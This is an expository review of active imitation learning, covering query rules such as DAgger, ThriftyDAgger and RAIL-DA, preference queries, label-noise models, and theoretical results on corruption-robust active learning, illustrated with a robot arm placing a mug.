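# Sample efficiency and robustness when a policy learns by choosing its own queries

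## What active learning of policies is and what robustness means

Active learning is a kind of machine learning in which the learner helps choose its own training data. Ordinarily, someone collects examples, labels all of them and fits a model to them. An active learner starts with few or no labels, chooses the next case to ask about based on the answers so far, and refits its model as answers come in. This is attractive because labeling can take a lot of work. Zhu (2023) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning* that labeling the ImageNet picture collection took 48,940 annotators and more than two years.

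Most of this research concerns classifiers, which sort pictures or documents into categories, but the same idea applies to policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, a robot arm might have to grasp a mug and put it on a shelf, a task much like the running example in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026). The state includes the joint angles, the gripper opening and the mug's position. An action is a small movement, and one attempt, or episode, lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. The teacher here is a person who knows the job, but it could also be a program or a larger model. Each time the arm asks the teacher which way to move, it makes one query. Sample efficiency means how few queries the arm needs to reach a given performance.

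### From demonstrations to chosen queries

The simplest way to train the arm is behavior cloning, which involves no questions. The person steers the arm through the task several times, a recorder stores the state and action at every step, and a supervised learner fits a policy to those pairs. Its weakness is that the demonstrations cover only the states that a competent person passes through. If the cloned policy closes the gripper a centimeter too far to the left, the mug tips into a position that no demonstration contains, and the next action is mostly a guess.

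*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a cloned policy can do than its teacher. If each step costs at most 1 and the cloned policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, its total cost over H steps can exceed the teacher's by at most H²ε. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the most an episode can cost. Quadratic growth in H does occur in some problems.

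The same paper introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The teacher first demonstrates the task and the learner clones the demonstrations. Then the learner's own policy moves the arm, the teacher gives the right action for every state the arm reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new pairs together. After several rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation. With DAgger, the extra cost is about uHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error on states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. With u = 2, the earlier example of 100 steps and 1 percent errors gives 2 instead of 100.

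The value of u is small when a mistake only nudges a mug off center, but it can grow with H when the mug falls and breaks, because the teacher cannot undo the damage. In that case, the guarantee is no better than that of behavior cloning. Gao and colleagues point out that the result also assumes a "no-regret" learning algorithm (one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight) and a policy that can achieve low error on the visited states.

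DAgger needs many labels because the teacher labels every state on every run. *RoboCopilot* (2025), a system for teaching robots by taking over their controls, is motivated partly by the observation that people find it hard to label a run after it ends, especially in manipulation. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), the person instead watches the robot, takes the controls when things go wrong, and supplies labels only while in control. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) call such methods human-gated and contrast them with robot-gated methods, where the robot decides when to call for help. Only robot-gated methods are active learning in the strict sense, because the learner chooses when to query.

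*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) defines a setting in which the learner tries to find a policy nearly as good as the teacher's with as few queries as possible. In each query, the learner shows the teacher any single state and gets back the action the teacher would take there. The learner can also run a simulator without limit.

Methods for choosing which pictures a classifier should ask about do not carry over directly to policies. A classifier picks its queries from a pool of unlabeled pictures that resemble those it will later have to sort. The corresponding pool for a policy would hold the states that the teacher's policy visits, but the learner could get it only by having the teacher carry out the task, which uses up the queries it wants to save. Treating all conceivable states as equally relevant is a poor substitute. When Judah and colleagues let learners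 query that way on a simulated bicycle, almost all the queries went to states where no answer is useful, because the bicycle had already fallen or could no longer avoid falling.

RAIL-DA addresses this by estimating the missing pool of states. The learner trains five policies on random resamples of the labels it has, runs each in the simulator, and gathers the states they reach. It scores each state by multiplying the disagreement among the five policies by how densely the gathered states cluster around it. It then asks the teacher to label the top-scoring state and repeats the process with that label added. On cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, RAIL-DA reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 queries, while labeling states along the teacher's own path took about 100 queries to come close. Without the density factor, RAIL-DA did worse on cart-pole,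 the bicycle task and a battle game, but about as well on a driving task, because nearly every state there is informative.

In theory, the savings can be larger. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed for a total loss of at most ε from the order of H³/ε to the order of H log(H³/ε) if the teacher never errs, the learner's policy class contains the teacher's policy, and the problem is otherwise favorable. In the worst case, the same analysis allows for the active learner needing H times more labels than the passive one.

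### How a learner decides what to ask

A query rule, also called an acquisition function, uses the current model to choose the next query. Uncertainty sampling picks the cases where the model is least certain. For the arm, that could be any state where the policy gives "left" and "right" nearly equal probability. Confidence-based autonomy, an older method that Judah and colleagues included in their comparison, roughly amounts to running the policy until its confidence drops below a threshold and then making a query. On cart-pole, it learned quickly but got stuck at a mediocre level because it became confident too early and stopped making queries.

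Ensemble disagreement estimates uncertainty by training several policies on different resamples of the data and comparing their actions, instead of relying on a single policy's confidence. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) uses this spread, called doubt, to decide when the teacher should act. The usual justification is that policies trained on the same labels agree where labels are plentiful and differ where they are missing. But policies can also differ because more than one action is acceptable, as when a person lifts a mug by the handle one time and by the rim the next. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, object that disagreement over actions mixes this variety with ignorance, and that more labels would remove only the ignorance. A learner that cannot distinguish the two keeps querying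 the teacher about situations it can already handle.

The CRSAIL rule ignores actions and measures how novel a state is. It queries the teacher when the distance from a visited state to the fifth-nearest labeled state exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set once, from the states that the first cloned policy visits. On three simulated control tasks, CRSAIL made about 3, 28 and 37 percent as many queries as DAgger and still matched or exceeded the teacher's reward on average. On the third task, a hopping robot, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer queries than CRSAIL.

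Researchers have also applied novelty rules to the large vision-language-action models that now control many robots, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) score how far an observation lies from the training demonstrations inside a single trained model. In their tests, selecting new demonstrations by this score worked about as well as selecting them by disagreement between two separately trained policies. SAVE, the disagreement-based procedure they compare against, needed at least 22 percent fewer demonstrations than the other selection strategies in its own earlier evaluation.

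A state can be familiar and still dangerous. Every demonstration includes the last centimeter before the mug touches the shelf, where a small error does damage. Hoque and colleagues therefore add predicted risk. Their method, ThriftyDAgger, learns to estimate the robot's chance of finishing the task from a given state. It calls the person when that chance is low or when ensemble disagreement, which they call novelty, is high. The supervisor only has to set how often the robot may interrupt. For agents that operate websites, *When and What to Teach* (2026) proposes a different rule, which estimates from past outcomes whether the teacher could solve the current failure.

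All of these scores are proxies and can be wrong. In one case from a simulated driving comparison in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), an uncertainty score stayed low just before a safety violation and rose while the car was driving correctly.

### Asking for preferences

People often find it easier to judge a movement than to specify one. In a preference query the teacher sees two short clips of behavior, A and B, and says which is better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) also lets the person call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. The learner then needs a model of how such answers arise, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards that the learner's current reward model assigns to the steps of clip A. The probability that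 the person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, and a policy then learns to maximize the resulting reward. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) describes this procedure for simulated robots. The formula is the same for language models, with two responses to one prompt in place of the clips. A wrong answer therefore affects the policy through the reward.

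Under this formula, the person picks the better clip about 88 percent of the time if the two sums differ by 2, and is equally likely to pick either clip if the sums are equal. A rule that seeks the greatest uncertainty about the predicted answer, one natural reading of the approach in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), favors pairs with a predicted probability near one half. But an ensemble's average prediction can be one half for two different reasons. Half the models may predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, in which case the answer helps show which half is right. Or all of them may predict 0.5 and be right, in which case the answer adds no useful information. Queries about actions have the same problem.

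In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticized existing rules because they choose questions by the robot's uncertainty about the response and ignore how easy the question is for the human. They proposed using information gain instead, which balances what the robot would learn from an answer against the person's ability to give it. In simulations and a user study, this led to faster learning and easier questions.

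### Three things called robustness

Gao and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. A trained policy is robust to disturbance if it still performs the task when somebody bumps the table, the camera has shifted, or the mug is heavier than any in the demonstrations. A policy can score well on ordinary tests without being robust in this way. Keller and colleagues note that high scores on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, may reflect memorized layouts and instructions, and may drop when the lighting, viewpoint or wording changes.

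Robustness to the teacher concerns training. The milder case is accidental error, where the person is tired, misreads the scene, or does not know the answer. These errors may affect every query with equal probability or concentrate in the hard cases, and the difference is large for a learner that seeks out hard cases. Zhu remarks that most existing guarantees for active learning rest on restrictive low-noise assumptions. Judah and colleagues assume in their proofs that the teacher always gives the same, correct answer.

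Deliberate corruption needs separate treatment because the errors are not random. An attacker may control some of the teacher's answers or plant candidates in the pool from which the learner chooses. The second attack is possible only because the learner selects its queries by a rule. An attacker who knows the rule can design candidates that it will select. A policy can be robust in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a robot arm trained on correct answers may still fail when the table shakes. Another arm may recover from every bump but put the mug in the wrong place because an attacker corrupted the answers it learned from.

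Papers use the word "robustness" inconsistently. By empirical robustness, Firouzkouhi and colleagues mean that results change little with the settings of their rule. *RoboCopilot* (2025) credits DAgger-style methods with better sample efficiency and robustness than behavior cloning. This does not rule out a trade-off between the two, because behavior cloning is not the same learner with randomly chosen queries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing queries.

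### The trade-off as a claim that could be false

Let P(n, d) be the performance of a policy after n queries when conditions are disturbed to degree d. Here d can stand for the force of a push, the teacher's error rate, or the share of answers that an attacker controls, and d = 0 means clean conditions. The advantage of a query rule over the random baseline is

$$G(n,d) = P_{\text{rule}}(n,d) - P_{\text{random}}(n,d).$$

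The claim applies to rules that outperform random querying when there is no disturbance, so that G(n, 0) > 0. The weak form is that this advantage shrinks as d grows, because the rule's policy loses more performance than the policy learned from random queries. The strong form is that G becomes negative, so random queries would have been the better choice. If G stays constant or increases as d grows, the claim is false for that rule and disturbance.

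The two forms differ in practical importance. Suppose the arm succeeds in 90 percent of attempts when trained on chosen queries and 80 percent when trained on random ones, and a shaking table lowers these rates to 60 and 55 percent. The weak form holds because the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the arm trained on chosen queries is still the better choice. Some shrinkage is also a matter of arithmetic, since the gap between two success rates must approach zero as both rates do.

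A fair comparison with random querying gives both methods the same number of queries. The main tables for CRSAIL instead hold the number of simulator steps equal and let the query counts differ. Random querying should also draw from the same candidate states as the rule it is compared with. On the bicycle task, drawing from all possible states produces a baseline that almost any method beats. Judah and colleagues also tested a variant that draws from the same candidates as the rule, and RAIL-DA beat it on the bicycle too, under clean conditions.

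One reason to expect a trade-off between sample efficiency and robustness is that active learning can concentrate its queries in a small part of the state space. On cart-pole, RAIL-DA's queries cluster along the line where the teacher's choice flips from left to right, while the passive learner's queries are spread more widely. This is harmless for a linear policy, because the line determines its action everywhere else. The line does not determine a neural network's actions elsewhere, and a push may move the cart-pole into a region where the network has hardly any labels.

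The other reason is that people may give more wrong answers on hard cases. Near the boundary between going left and going right, the person hesitates too. Hoque and colleagues warn that human feedback may be unreliable in states far from those the person would visit, which are the states a novelty rule selects. A learner that limits its queries also discards near-duplicates, so it loses the repeated answers that could have outvoted a mistake.

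DAgger, by contrast, is based on the intuition that asking for labels where the policy fails teaches it to recover. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart around a track that floats in space. Under behavior cloning, training on more laps brought no improvement because the laps were nearly alike and contained no mistakes to recover from. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped from a distance and never showed how to get free. Policies that received labels in those stuck positions learned to get free.

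If a bump on the table puts the arm in the same states its own mistakes used to, labels for those states should protect it against both. The kart experiment cannot confirm this, because nothing outside pushed the kart and every fall came from the policy's own steering. The experiment also used labels for every state the kart visited, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery would remain if a query rule had kept only a few of them.

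## What theory proves about selected labels that are wrong or unrepresentative

Most of the relevant theory concerns binary classifiers. A policy that makes only one decision, between two actions, is a binary classifier, and a small example of this kind shows how a wrong label can harm an active learner more than a passive one.

Suppose a mug can stand at any of 1,024 positions along a shelf, all equally likely. The robot arm should reach for it from the left at positions before some threshold, and from the right at the threshold and beyond. The learner has to find the threshold.

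Binary search starts by asking about position 512. If the answer is "right", the threshold lies at 512 or earlier, and if it is "left", the threshold lies later. Either answer eliminates half of the candidates. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten correct answers leave exactly one candidate.

Now suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer, because it never returns to the half it has discarded. Say the threshold is 300 and the teacher mistakenly answers "left" at 512. The search continues in positions 513 to 1,024, and even if the other nine answers are correct, it ends at 513. The arm then reaches from the wrong side at 213 positions. If only the first answer is wrong, the arm reaches from the wrong side at a quarter of the positions, averaged over all possible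 thresholds. If only the second is wrong, it does so at an eighth of them, and if only the tenth is wrong, at a single position.

A simple fix is to ask each question seven times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong with probability 0.0027, so the chance of an error in at least one of the ten rounds is below 3 percent. This takes 70 queries instead of 10. A learner that ends each round as soon as four answers agree is equally reliable and uses about 44 queries on average.

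With this kind of noise, choosing queries is still much better than drawing them at random. Seventy random labels would lie about 14 positions apart, and fewer than 1 in 200 such samples would include both positions next to the threshold.

A single wrong label does little damage in a large random sample. Suppose the learner has 200 random labels and picks the threshold that disagrees with the fewest of them. Moving the threshold past one wrong label removes one disagreement but adds one for every correct label it passes. A single wrong label can therefore shift the threshold past at most two labeled positions, about 1 percent of the shelf, and usually doesn't shift it at all. This differs from binary search partly because one label among 200 matters less than one among the ten in binary search. But the damage in binary search also depends on when the wrong answer comes, while the order of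 answers makes no difference in a random sample.

### Where repetition stops helping

Repeating a query helps only if the teacher's mistakes are independent. A program with a bug gives the same wrong answer all seven times, and a person who has misunderstood the task may do the same. The majority answer is then no better than a single answer, and the chance of success falls back to 0.35.

Much of the theory assumes this situation, in which every case has one label and asking again returns the same one. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) have the learner ask about neighboring cases instead. The learner divides the cases into cells, the great majority of which have a nearly constant correct answer, and takes a majority vote within a cell. On the shelf, this would mean asking about positions 509 to 515 instead of asking seven times about 512. This works well until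 the last few rounds, when the threshold falls inside the group, so the learner gets within a few positions of the threshold but cannot count on finding it exactly. The neighbors' errors also have to be independent. If something blocks the teacher's view of one stretch of the shelf, all seven answers may be wrong.

When the teacher's error rate is near one half, the learner must ask each question many times. If the teacher errs with probability ½ − γ, the learner needs on the order of 1/γ² answers for a reliable majority. To match the reliability of the seven answers above, it needs about 180 answers per question at an error rate of 40 percent and about 19,000 at 49 percent. Binary search makes this worse because its queries quickly approach the threshold, where a person is most likely to hesitate.

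If the teacher answers "right" 51 percent of the time, a classifier that chooses "left" disagrees with the teacher only two percentage points more often, so a good algorithm can give up on such cases while adding little error. This argument is weaker for policies. A teacher may be evenly split between two grasps because the camera view is poor, and the theory would then treat choosing the wrong one as a negligible mistake even if it knocks the mug off the shelf.

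An adversary can make the search fail with far fewer wrong answers than it usually takes when errors are random. One wrong answer is enough to defeat plain binary search if it is the first. To defeat the repaired version, the adversary has to corrupt four of the seven answers in the first round, which is under 6 percent of all 70 answers. Random errors at a rate of 10 percent corrupt about seven of the 70 but nearly always do no harm, because four of them rarely fall in the same round.

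### Four models of a teacher who errs

Theorists sort these situations by what they assume about η(x), the probability that the teacher answers "right" in case x. The correct answer is the more probable one.

| Noise model | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Constant | The teacher errs with the same probability, below one half, in every case |
| Bounded (Massart) | The error probability varies but never exceeds some β below one half |
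| Tsybakov | The share of cases where η(x) is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1 |
| Agnostic | Nothing, except that the best rule in the learner's class disagrees with the teacher in a share ν of cases |

The bounded model excludes a teacher whose labels become nearly random close to the decision boundary. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) give blurry images and ambiguous text as reasons to prefer the Tsybakov model, which permits arbitrarily noisy cases as long as they are rare. A smaller α allows more of them. With the model's constant set to 1, up to 10 percent of cases may have a label probability within 0.1 of one half when α is 0.5, and up to 77 percent when α is 0.1.

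The agnostic model also applies when the teacher never errs but the right behavior is too complicated for any rule in the class to match. In that case, ν is still positive.

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, showed how to convert any active learner built for a perfect teacher into one that tolerates bounded noise, while keeping exponential savings over random labels. Kääriäinen also questions whether assuming bounded noise is any more realistic than assuming no noise. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) analyzes a richer kind of query, in which the learner asks the teacher to point out an example of a given class. These queries have an enormous advantage when the teacher is perfect, but only a modest one at larger noise rates, even when the noise is bounded.

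### How much choosing can save

Even with a perfect teacher, the savings depend on the kind of rule the learner has to find. A common type of active learner keeps every rule that still fits the labels and asks only about cases on which the surviving rules disagree. The original method of this type has the name CAL, after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. Its savings depend on the disagreement coefficient, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes as the share of cases that are still ambiguous among rules of error at most r, relative to r:

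$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r>\varepsilon} \frac{\Pr[\text{two rules within distance } r \text{ of the best one disagree}]}{r}.$$

Here the distance between two rules is the share of cases in which they choose differently. On the shelf, the thresholds within 1 percent of the true one lie up to ten positions away on either side. They disagree with one another on about 20 positions, or 2 percent, so the coefficient is about 2. The region worth asking about shrinks as the error falls.

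In a second task, the arm should reach from the left everywhere except possibly in one short stretch of unknown position and length. If there is no such stretch, every rule that puts a ten-position stretch somewhere is within 1 percent of the truth. Together these stretches cover the whole shelf, so the coefficient is about 100. A "left" answer at one position gives almost no information about the others, so choosing the next question cleverly does not help much. Learning a policy with rare exceptions is more like this second task than the first.

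Hanneke and Yang replace the coefficient with a quantity that does not depend on how often each case occurs. Their star number is the size of the largest set of cases where, starting from one rule in the class, switching to another rule in the class can change the answer on any single case without changing the others. It is 2 for thresholds, about 2/w for stretches that cover at least a fraction w of the shelf, and infinite for stretches of any length and for straight-line boundaries in two or more dimensions. The disagreement coefficient and several rival measures equal the star number in the worst case. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, point out that only such worst-case bounds justify the coefficient, so an algorithm may do better on a particular problem.

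One of the rival measures helps explain why active learning's label savings come with fragility. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, count the fewest labels that would rule out the same candidates as the whole labeled set does. For a threshold that number is two, the last "left" and the first "right". Because so few labels determine the result, an active learner can learn quickly, but an error in one of them does a lot of damage.

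The exponential savings disappear when the noise is arbitrary. Kääriäinen proved that for any class of rules, and any ν larger than ε, there is a problem on which the best rule has error ν and an active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² queries to get within ε of that error. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) raised the bound to kν²/ε², where k is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way.

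Their proof constructs a difficult problem with k cases. One case is common and always has the same answer. The other k − 1 are rare, and the teacher's answers there are only slightly better than coin tosses. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the common case comes up 76 percent of the time, and in each rare case the teacher gives the more probable answer only 58 percent of the time. Settling one rare case takes on the order of 144 answers, however the learner chooses its questions. But an active learner can skip the common case, on which a random sample wastes about three quarters of its labels. In general, random labels need on the order of kν/ε², so choosing saves a factor of about 1/ν.

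Letting the classifier decline to decide changes the goal, which avoids the lower bound and brings back exponential savings. Zhu achieves these savings with an efficient algorithm and without assuming low noise. For the robot arm, declining would mean handing the most ambiguous states to a person, so someone would still have to be available after training.

Tsybakov noise lies between these extremes. Hanneke and Yang compared the best active and passive learners on the hardest problem in each class and found that active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning once ε is small enough. The table gives their rates at ε = 0.01 without constants or logarithms, so only the trend down each column is meaningful.

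| α (smaller is noisier) | Random labels | Saving, thresholds | Saving, straight-line boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 158 | 63-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.1 | 6,310 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |

For thresholds, the saving from active learning shrinks steadily as the teacher gets noisier, as the weak form of the trade-off predicts. For straight-line boundaries, the saving first grows, because active learning has almost no worst-case advantage when there is little noise, and moderate noise hurts the passive learner more than the active one. When α is 0.5 or lower, the only property of the class that matters is its VC dimension.

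Their algorithm achieves this by combining votes among neighbors and limiting the queries it spends on the noisiest cells, which it identifies by estimating how variable the answers in each cell are. Such cells are rare under the Tsybakov condition. Hanneke and Yang expect the algorithm to need a very large supply of unlabeled cases.

### The best algorithm and the usual one

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled the open question for agnostic noise. It proves that, for every class of rules, the leading term in the number of queries the best active learner needs is smaller than for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. Earlier guarantees multiplied ν²/ε² by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, which can be as large as 1/ν and cancel the whole saving. Hanneke removed this multiplier.

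At ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.1, active learning needs on the order of 100 labels times the VC dimension, while passive learning needs on the order of 1,000 times the VC dimension. At ν = 0.4, the figures are 1,600 and 4,000. The advantage shrinks as the noise grows but does not reverse. So for the best algorithm on the worst problem in each class, theory supports the weak form of the trade-off and counts against the strong form. The theorem is compatible with an older negative result in *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011), which found that active learning need not improve the order of growth under arbitrary noise. If ν stays fixed while ε shrinks, both figures grow as 1/ε², and the saving is a constant factor.

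These results don't support plain uncertainty sampling, which is a different algorithm. Hanneke and colleagues describe the strategy behind the 2025 theorem as adaptively isolating regions by the variance of their labels. Their own method for random labels similarly looks for pairs of rules that have almost the same error rate but disagree on many cases. This is a sign that noise is obscuring which rule is better, so the algorithm treats the region where they disagree separately.

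Uncertainty sampling does not keep such records, and a guarantee for the best algorithm does not apply to it. Like ensemble disagreement, it cannot distinguish positions where the teacher's answer is ambiguous from positions the policy has not yet learned. It therefore keeps querying positions where the teacher is almost evenly split, although each answer is least useful there.

The theorem also covers only the leading term. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound has another term, the smaller of the star number and 1/ε. For straight-line boundaries and ε = 0.01, this term is on the order of 100 queries even if the noise is negligible. It is larger than the leading term when ν is small.

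Some active learners have a weaker but useful guarantee. Hanneke (2011) notes in *Rates of convergence in active learning* that A², the first active learner with guarantees under arbitrary noise, provably never does much worse than fitting the same class to labels for randomly chosen examples. Uncertainty sampling has no general guarantee of this kind.

### When an adversary controls some answers

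The noise models above assume that label noise follows the same pattern throughout training. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) drops that assumption. In its setting, n cases arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request each label. An adversary fixes in advance how far the labels in each round will depart from the uncorrupted ones. The total corruption C is the sum of these departures, so 50 completely corrupted rounds contribute 50 to C.

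A passive learner sees all n labels and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. As long as C is at most n/8, the corruption adds an error proportional to νC/n, regardless of when the corrupted rounds occur. If C grows more slowly than n, this added error approaches zero as n grows.

RobustCAL, the classical active method here, asks only about cases on which the surviving rules disagree. From time to time it deletes every rule that does worse than the current best by more than a margin. Chen and colleagues show that the usual margin is too narrow, because even limited corruption can make the method delete the best rule when ν is well above zero. They widen the margin by half the share of cases on which the rule being tested and the current best differ. With this change, RobustCAL is as accurate as the passive learner and needs almost as few labels as it would without an adversary,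 provided that at every checkpoint t the corruption so far is at most t/8.

That condition fails when the corruption comes early. Suppose n is 10,000 and the adversary corrupts only the first 100 rounds, or 1 percent of the total. The passive learner easily tolerates this, but RobustCAL may delete the best rule during those rounds, and later uncorrupted answers cannot bring it back. This is the same failure that the false answer at position 512 caused, and it can happen even though RobustCAL has a safety margin.

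Their fix, CALruption, never deletes a rule. It works in epochs, each four times as long as the one before, and keeps an estimate of how much worse each rule is than the best. It queries a case with high probability if promising rules disagree on it and with low probability if only poor rules do. It therefore keeps collecting some evidence about a rule that looks bad because of early corruption, and the rule's estimate recovers as uncorrupted answers accumulate. Chen and colleagues took the idea from an algorithm for multi-armed bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards.

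CALruption has three drawbacks. It needs extra labels on the order of C. Its error grows by C/n in general, while the passive learner's grows by only νC/n, although the two are often close. It also needs about 1/ε² unlabeled cases, while RobustCAL needs ν/ε² + 1/ε. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, both methods use roughly 100 labels when there is no corruption, but CALruption needs 10,000 cases and RobustCAL needs 1,100. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the extra cases are avoidable. If corruption grows with the number of cases, the extra cases also bring in more corruption, and the modified RobustCAL is the better choice.

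These figures leave out very large constants. Taken literally, the theorem for CALruption requires more than seven billion unlabeled cases at ε = 0.01. Neither method is computationally efficient, since both must track all the rules in the class. The result shows that an active learner can recover from early corruption with a moderate number of additional labels, but it does not provide a method for training a robot.

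The number of unlabeled cases required matters more for policies than for image classifiers, because unlabeled pictures are often easy to get, while a physical arm has to move to reach each new state. The theorem also assumes a relatively weak adversary, which cannot react to the learner's queries. Chen and colleagues leave a stronger, adaptive adversary to future work.

### Correct answers from an unrepresentative sample

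A selected sample can mislead a learner even if every answer in it is correct. In the shelf example, suppose a post stands in front of the shelf, so that the arm should reach from the left along the first 45 percent, from the right along the next 10 percent, from the left along the next 5 percent, and from the right along the last 40 percent. The learner still looks for a single threshold. The best one is at 45 percent, and it is wrong only between 55 and 60 percent.

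Suppose the learner starts with two labels, "left" at 20 percent and "right" at 94 percent. Uncertainty sampling queries the midpoint between the nearest "left" and "right" labels, so the learner queries 57 percent and gets the label "left". It then queries about 75, 66, 62 and 59 percent, closing in on 60. It never queries the stretch from 45 to 55 percent, where its policy is wrong. Its final error is 10 percent, and further queries only locate the 60 percent mark more precisely. A learner that queried random points would eventually find the best threshold, at 45 percent, which has half the error.

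Statisticians call a learner inconsistent if it can miss the best rule in its class even with unlimited labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that early active learners, including CAL, are inconsistent whenever no rule in the class fits the data perfectly.

Importance weighting corrects for unrepresentative selection of labels. When a case arrives, the learner computes a probability p and asks for the label with that probability. Each label it receives enters the training set with weight 1/p. Each case then counts for p × 1/p = 1 on average, so the weighted error of any fixed rule equals its true error on average. Suppose p never falls below 0.1 in the example. The neglected stretch holds about 102 positions. In one pass along the shelf, the learner asks for the labels of roughly ten of them, each with weight 10, which restores the stretch's proper influence.

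If p, the probability of requesting a label, always stays above some minimum, the learner is consistent for any distribution and any finite class of rules. But the guarantee is loose. It allows up to 2/p² times as many labels as passive learning, with p at its minimum, which is 200 times for a minimum of 0.1. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore also propose setting p to the largest difference in loss between any two surviving candidate rules. This version needs no minimum, and it is never much less accurate than a passive learner that sees every label.

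In their experiments, a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 5s queried less than a third of the labels and did about as well as one trained on all of them. A version based on ten decision trees queried between 40 and 82 percent of the labels on five standard data sets. Its error was within a percentage point of the passive learner's on four of them and three points lower on the fifth. The passive learner had all the labels in these comparisons, so we can't tell from them how the method would compare with a learner given the same number of randomly chosen labels.

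Weighting each answer by 1/p, where p is the probability that the learner asks about that case, keeps the learner from ignoring cases it seldom asks about. But it gives the teacher's mistakes on those cases more influence. A wrong answer about a case with p = 0.1 counts as ten wrong answers. CALruption uses an estimator that resists extreme values partly for this reason.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, adapt the idea to a fixed pool of cases. Weights of 1/p alone do not work there, because a learner cannot choose the same case twice and so the available pool changes after each query. If the pool has N cases, the learner labels M of them in total, and it chose the m-th with probability q, their weight is

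$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right).$$

With purely random choice, every weight is 1. In a pool of 1,000 cases with 100 labels, a first choice made with ten times the random probability gets a weight of about 0.19, and one made with a tenth of the random probability gets about 9.1. The method requires that every remaining case have some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-scoring case violates this requirement, but mixing in an occasional random choice fixes the problem.

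The weights improved linear regression, where each label affects the whole fitted line. For neural networks, removing the bias often did nothing or made the trained model worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A flexible network trained on few labels fits them too closely, so its training loss is too low. Selected cases tend to be harder than average, which raises the training loss, so the two effects can partly cancel. They say this is why active learning with neural networks has worked in practice even though nearly everyone ignores the bias.

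Most current policies are neural networks, so an unrepresentative set of queries is not by itself a sign that the policy will be poor. But the benefit that Farquhar and colleagues found applies to new cases from the same population as the pool, and is not evidence about how a policy performs under disturbance. The weights also have no fixed population to correct the sample toward, because each round of training changes the states the policy visits. Weights computed for an earlier policy correct the sample toward states that the new policy may no longer visit.

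## What theory proves about learning a policy from a noisy teacher

Noise in a teacher's demonstrations can change which states a policy trains on, because each action helps determine the next state. If the person steering the robot arm slips and knocks over the mug, the recording contains one wrong action followed by many states in which the task has already failed. A wrong label, by contrast, doesn't change which pictures a classifier trains on.

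### How noise spoils a recording

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a teacher who knows the task but sometimes slips. At each step the teacher follows a clean policy π* with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws an action from a noise policy ν:

$$\pi^\star_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

The learner sees only the noisy teacher but has to do as well as the clean policy. To give it the best chance, suppose it knows η and ν exactly.

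A learner that has only recordings will rarely see a long task done without a slip. With η = 0.1, a 50-step recording has no slips with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 194. With 200 steps, the chance is about 1 in 1.4 billion. If a slip ruins everything after it, as when the mug breaks, a recording can show how to do the last step only if there was no slip before it.

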